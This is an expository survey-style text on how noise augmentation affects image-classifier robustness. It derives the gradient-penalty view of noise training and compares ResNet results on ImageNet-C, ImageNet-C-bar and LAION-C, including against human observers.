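Weak noise in the training data has nearly the same effect as a penalty on the network's gradient, as Christopher Bishop showed in 1995. Let L(x) be the loss on input x, with the correct answer held fixed. Training on noisy copies minimizes the average of L(x + σε) instead of L(x). For small σ,

L(x + σε) ≈ L(x) + σ(∇L(x)·ε) + ½σ²(εᵀHε),

where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The middle term averages to zero, and only the diagonal of H remains:

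average loss ≈ L(x) + ½σ² · (sum of the diagonal entries of H).

Now suppose the network has one output f(x) and the loss is the squared error ½(f(x) − y)². Differentiating twice gives

average loss ≈ L(x) + ½σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + ½σ²(f(x) − y) · (sum of the second derivatives of f).

If the network fits the data well, f(x) − y is positive about as often as it is negative, so the last term roughly cancels over the training set. The remaining term penalizes the squared length of the gradient. For a linear model, this is exact at every noise level because the second derivatives of f are zero, and the penalty is ½σ²‖w‖², which is ordinary weight decay.

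Classifiers usually train with a different loss. With two classes and a margin g, it is ln(1 + e^(−g)), and the same steps lead to

penalty ≈ ½σ² · p(1 − p) · ‖∇g(x)‖²,

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. (This leaves out the curvature of g.) The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shortening the gradient or by increasing the margin, and both lower the error under noise. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant would also shrink the formula without making the network more robust, but σ‖∇g‖ would then be too large for the approximation to hold.

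The derivation applies to both plain and residual networks. Training on noise acts on the gradient of the whole network, so changes to the weights of other layers can compensate for a layer that amplifies noise.

### Tuned noise on ImageNet

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in every batch. They tuned σ and found that about 0.5 worked best, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. For an image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, it gives a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 decibels before clipping. The small-noise formula no longer applies at this strength, so the network has to learn to recognize heavily damaged images.

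The table compares this network with others that started from the same design. The fourth column shows the average over the twelve corruptions other than the three noise types.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | Without noise types | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 29% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 58% |
| Gaussian noise, five levels | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 67% |
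| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 41% |

Training at σ = 0.5 doubled accuracy under Gaussian noise and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.2 points. The noise levels in the third row are the five that ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise. The noise-trained network did best on the noise it was trained on and gained less on the other corruptions.

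For the fourth row, Rusak and colleagues trained a second, small network to generate noise. It draws a random value for each pixel independently and learns the distribution that most often makes the classifier fail. The classifier and the generator then train in turns. To measure the effect, Rusak and colleagues increased random noise on each image until the classifier's answer was wrong. With Gaussian noise, the median length of the noise vector at that point was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after training at σ = 0.5 and 137 after training on adversarial noise. These lengths correspond to typical changes of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.35 in each of the image's 150,528 values.

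Differences between architectures are smaller than the gain from training on noise. With ordinary training, ResNet-152 reaches 36% under Gaussian noise, 6 points more than ResNet-50, which has a third as many layers. AlexNet reaches 11%. Training ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 adds 29 points under Gaussian noise, more than the 24-point difference between AlexNet and ResNet-152. The normalized VGG-19 and ResNet-50 differ by about 2 points.

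When ImageNet-C's noise types are excluded, however, leaving only corruptions that neither network was trained on, the ordinary ResNet-152 reaches 47.9% accuracy, slightly more than the noise-trained ResNet-50. The three noise types make up a fifth of ImageNet-C but account for about three fifths of the gain from training at σ = 0.5.

Earlier attempts were much less successful, probably because of the noise level and the training procedure. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned ResNet-50 to give similar outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image. This raised the mean corruption error at every setting and did not help with unseen noise. They used uniform noise of at most ±0.1, which has a σ of no more than 0.06. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise but trained Inception v3 from scratch, and gained little on other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues also got worse results when they trained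 ResNet-50 from scratch than when they started from a pretrained network.

These results do not include a matched pair of plain and residual networks. In other experiments, training on noise reduced the differences in robustness between designs. It almost eliminated ResNet-18's large advantage over VGG-11 under noise inside the layers in Wang and colleagues' study, and it shrank the lead of Yan and colleagues' neural ODEs. If the same happens with input noise, skip connections matter less for a network trained on the expected noise than for one trained on clean images.

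### From one noise to another

Training on one kind of noise does not always help with another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. They then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Every network was better than people at the distortion it had trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look much the same to people.

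Training on more distortions did not make networks robust to unseen noise. Two further networks were each trained on eight kinds of image, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on all eight kinds but classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly under the noise they had not seen. A network trained on that noise reached over 70%.

Two other studies found the opposite. Laugros and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on one kind of noise each, and the networks were also robust to the other kinds. Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on speckle noise alone, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 55% under Gaussian noise and from 24% to 49% under impulse noise.

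Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise, with salt-and-pepper noise replacing up to 95% of the pixels, compared with at most 27% in ImageNet-C. The difference in strength could matter because the linear approximation, under which different kinds of noise have much the same effect, holds only for weak noise. Strong noise changes which units are active, and the network can learn features that work only for the noise it has seen.

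The images also differed in contrast. Geirhos and colleagues converted pictures to grey and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The contrast reduction alone lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 decibels, and the training images with salt-and-pepper noise included none with such low contrast. But the networks trained on eight kinds of image still failed even though their training included low-contrast images, so contrast is not the whole explanation. Stored normalization statistics that fit only one kind of noise may have contributed.

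In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Noisy Images*, Nazaré, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues found that training small networks on moderate noise could raise their average accuracy across clean, noisy and denoised images, but that very heavy noise could lower it. They made 21 versions of each dataset: the original, ten noisy versions and a denoised copy of each noisy one. They trained one network on each version and tested it on all 21. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on clean images averaged 43.5% accuracy. Training with 20% salt-and-pepper noise raised the average to 56.9%, and Gaussian noise of σ = 40 on the 0–255 scale raised it to 51.8%, but 50% salt-and-pepper noise lowered it to 33.2%.

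Networks trained and tested on the same kind of noise were still less accurate than networks trained and tested on clean images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.1% with Gaussian noise of σ = 50 and 81.9% with clean images. Noise destroys some of the detail that distinguishes classes, and training cannot restore it. Denoising the images first did not reliably help. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, raised accuracy at 50% salt-and-pepper noise from 54.0% to 66.3%. The filter for Gaussian noise lowered accuracy at σ = 50 to 62.8%, probably because it blurred the images.

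Models trained on web images may already have learned from noisy pictures, even if nobody added noise. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They conclude that noise is no longer a distribution shift for models trained on such data. However, these models are not necessarily robust to strong noise. In Kim and colleagues' tests, transformers pre-trained on web images with CLIP lost more accuracy under Gaussian noise than those pre-trained on labelled ImageNet-21K images. Probably few web images are as noisy as those in the test, and later training on clean images may weaken what a model learned from the noisy ones.

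### From noise to blur, fog and contrast

The ResNets that Rusak and colleagues tested can be compared on each corruption. The last column shows a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial perturbations instead of random noise.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| Seen through rough glass | 27% | 38% | 33% | 31% |
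| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 61% | 56% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 39% | 47% | 45% | 21% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | 48% | 30% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 39% | 24% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 43% | 8% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 49% | 6% |

Training on noise helped most with corruptions that damage fine detail. It did not change accuracy on low-contrast images and slightly lowered accuracy in fog. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that noise training shifts a network's sensitivity from high to low spatial frequencies. A network that relies less on fine detail should lose less accuracy when blur or compression removes that detail. Fog and low contrast mainly change the broad patterns, which a noise-trained network relies on more.

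ResNet-152's greater depth, by contrast, helped with every corruption in the table, though often by less. Clean accuracy usually increases with depth too, and a more accurate network tends to do better everywhere.

Adversarial training showed a similar pattern to noise training, but with much larger losses. Lower clean accuracy (60.5%) explains part of the loss, but it cannot explain why accuracy in fog fell from 46% to 6%. A small gradient protects a network from small changes in any direction, but fog is a large change in a few directions.

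Laugros and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of blur withstood other kinds, but that robustness to blur does not help with Gaussian noise. One plausible reason is that blur removes fine detail, so a network can learn to manage without it yet still react to the false detail that noise adds.

Training on a broad mixture of distortions helped a little with Gaussian noise when the mixture left it out, and much more when the mixture included it. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 81% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise. A network trained on nine other distortions, including blur, rotations and changes of colour, kept 83%, and one trained on those nine plus Gaussian noise kept 96%.

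Later work still relies mostly on altered training images, which *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruptions. The paper also finds that features that stay reliable under Gaussian noise and fog become scarcer in deeper layers. This resembles the growth of noise with depth in random networks, but it also happens with fog, which is not random noise, so amplified noise cannot be the only cause.

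### Corruptions unlike the training images

A benchmark can exaggerate how far a method carries over if the training distortions happen to look like the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed a way to measure this resemblance. They apply a distortion t to a set of images and record f(t), the average change in the last hidden layer of a network trained on ordinary images. The distance between a training method and a corruption c is then

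distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over many sampled training distortions a.

The measure uses the smallest distance because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained on a mix of images, some with impulse noise and others with motion blur. The error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

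In one study, researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple distortions, such as rotations and colour changes. They measured the distance between the distorted training images and each corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error, so training on distortions that looked more like the corruption usually gave a lower error. The measure worked poorly for some corruptions, including fog and brightness, at least with some training methods.

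Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar to test networks on unfamiliar corruptions. They chose the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both benchmarks. All networks in the table are ResNet-50s. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square part of each image, and DeepAugment distorts images by altering an internal representation of them.

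| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

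Every method gained less on the new corruptions, and Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain. Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise method seems to have kept more, but almost all of that came from "blue sample noise", which scatters dark dots over the picture. The error on that corruption fell from 69% to 36%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their measure may be inaccurate for it. Across the other nine corruptions, the average gain was only 0.6 points, and the error rose on six of them, including a rise from 49% to 57% on a chequerboard pattern that hides parts of the image.

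Networks that were robust for other reasons did not show the same loss. ResNeSt-50, a later variant of ResNet-50, had an error of 44.4% on ImageNet-C and 41.6% on the new corruptions, and a small vision transformer had 44.5% and 41.1%. This suggests that a general improvement carries over to new corruptions better than training on a few distortions does. The comparison does not show that a better architecture caused the gain, because these networks differ from the ordinary ResNet-50 in both training and design.

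Mintun and colleagues still see value in augmentation. A simple training distortion can protect against many complicated corruptions that resemble it, and adding unrelated distortions to the mixture does little harm. AugMix and DeepAugment, which use broad mixtures, kept more than half of their gains. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend training on broad mixtures and holding back dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

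### From synthetic corruption to natural shift

Corruptions made by a computer leave a photograph's subject and composition unchanged, whereas in a natural shift the photographs themselves are different. ImageNetV2, for instance, is a second test set that researchers collected in nearly the same way as the original ImageNet test set, yet most models are less accurate on it.

Taori and colleagues plot accuracy under such shifts against standard accuracy to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. A model that is simply more accurate overall usually lies further up the trend line, while a model with effective robustness lies above the line.

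Rusak and colleagues' results can illustrate this, with the twelve corruptions other than noise on the vertical axis. Training at σ = 0.5 moves ResNet-50 from 76.1% and 42.3% to 75.9% and 47.1%, almost straight up. Taori and colleagues also calculate the relative robustness,

τ = accuracy on shifted data with the method − accuracy on shifted data without it,

which is 4.8 points here. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

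On natural shifts, few of the 204 models they tested achieved both, and none had large values for both. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) also warns that robustness to artificial changes does not necessarily imply robustness to natural ones, and adds that no one can test a classifier on every possible corruption.

Mintun and colleagues note that a study led by Dan Hendrycks conflicts with Taori and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a poor guide to robustness on real photographs. Mintun's group suggests that both studies could be right, because they used different corruptions and different photographs, and robustness should carry over only when the corruptions and photographs look alike. By this reasoning, training on noise should help with real photographs from dark rooms, where the sensor adds similar noise, but there is no reason to expect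 it to help with an unusual camera angle or an unfamiliar background.

Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on most natural shifts well, so a deep residual network should usually do better on them than a plain network that trained less successfully, even if the two are equally robust to noise. Taori and colleagues caution that on some shifts this relationship may also depend on the architecture, in which case one trend line would not fit both kinds of network.

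Training on web images makes such comparisons harder to interpret. CLIP models do much better than ImageNet models on the usual tests of natural shift, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that LAION-400M contains images in the styles that some of these tests use. A high score may therefore come from training on similar images, as it may for models trained on noise.

### Large models and people

In 2018, people were clearly better than networks at recognizing objects in noise. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing, and collected 82,880 answers. The participants were more accurate than ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on most of the twelve distortions, and their lead was particularly large under uniform noise and blur. The networks also became biased towards a few categories as the signal weakened,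 and under strong noise ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and distortions that are rare even on the web. Their benchmark, LAION-C, has six distortions, each at five strengths, and again uses 16 categories. One distortion rebuilds the picture from tiles of other photographs, another shifts strips of the image and its colour channels, and a third covers it with small patches from other images. The distortion in the "luminance" column brightens and darkens alternate squares.

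| Model or observer | All six | Mosaic of photographs | Shifted strips | Luminance | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 54.8% | 53.0% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 20.8% |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 57.8% | 52.6% | 68.2% | 98.6% | 22.4% |
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
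| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 29.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 35.7% |

ViT-L and EVA-G are large vision transformers, ConvNeXt-XXL is a large convolutional network, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal models that answer in words. Every model except ResNet-50 beat the average person overall, and three of the five, including ConvNeXt-XXL, beat the best person or came within half a point. People had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, far longer than in the 2018 experiment, so the models' lead is not due to a rushed human test.

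The human figures are less precise than they look in the table. Each of the 19 participants classified 600 pictures covering two distortions, so only about six people saw each distortion. The "best person" for each distortion is the best of those six or so, and no participant saw every distortion.

Scale and data have therefore closed the gap with people in overall accuracy on these distortions, but not on every one. The best people still do better on the mosaic and slightly better on shifted strips, where EVA-02, another large transformer, reaches 78.2%. Much of the models' advantage comes from the luminance pattern and from images partly covered by patches or shapes. At the highest strengths, the patches hide about 90% of the object. Li and colleagues think the models then use the remaining background, which could fail if an object appeared in an unusual place.

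Models and people also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measure the overlap with

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. For a person who is right 47% of the time and a model that is right 54% of the time, chance agreement is about 50%. A κ of 0.3 would mean that they agree on 65% of the pictures. The measured values were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, about the same as for older networks, so greater accuracy has not made the models' errors more human.

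The experiment cannot separate the effects of data, size and design, because the best models differ from ResNet-50 in all three. Skip connections do not explain the gap, since ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, ViT and EVA all have them. Large models still benefit from training on distorted images. When Li and colleagues trained a very large transformer on the six distortions, its average accuracy on them rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. This matches the 2018 result that networks can learn to handle almost any distortion included in their training.

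Good results on LAION-C do not necessarily carry over to ordinary noise, because none of its distortions adds random noise to each pixel. The rankings of 40 strong models on LAION-C and ImageNet-C had a rank correlation of 0.66, so about one pair of models in six was ordered differently. Li and colleagues did not test people on Gaussian noise, so their experiment does not show whether large models match people on it. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer multimodal models may do better.
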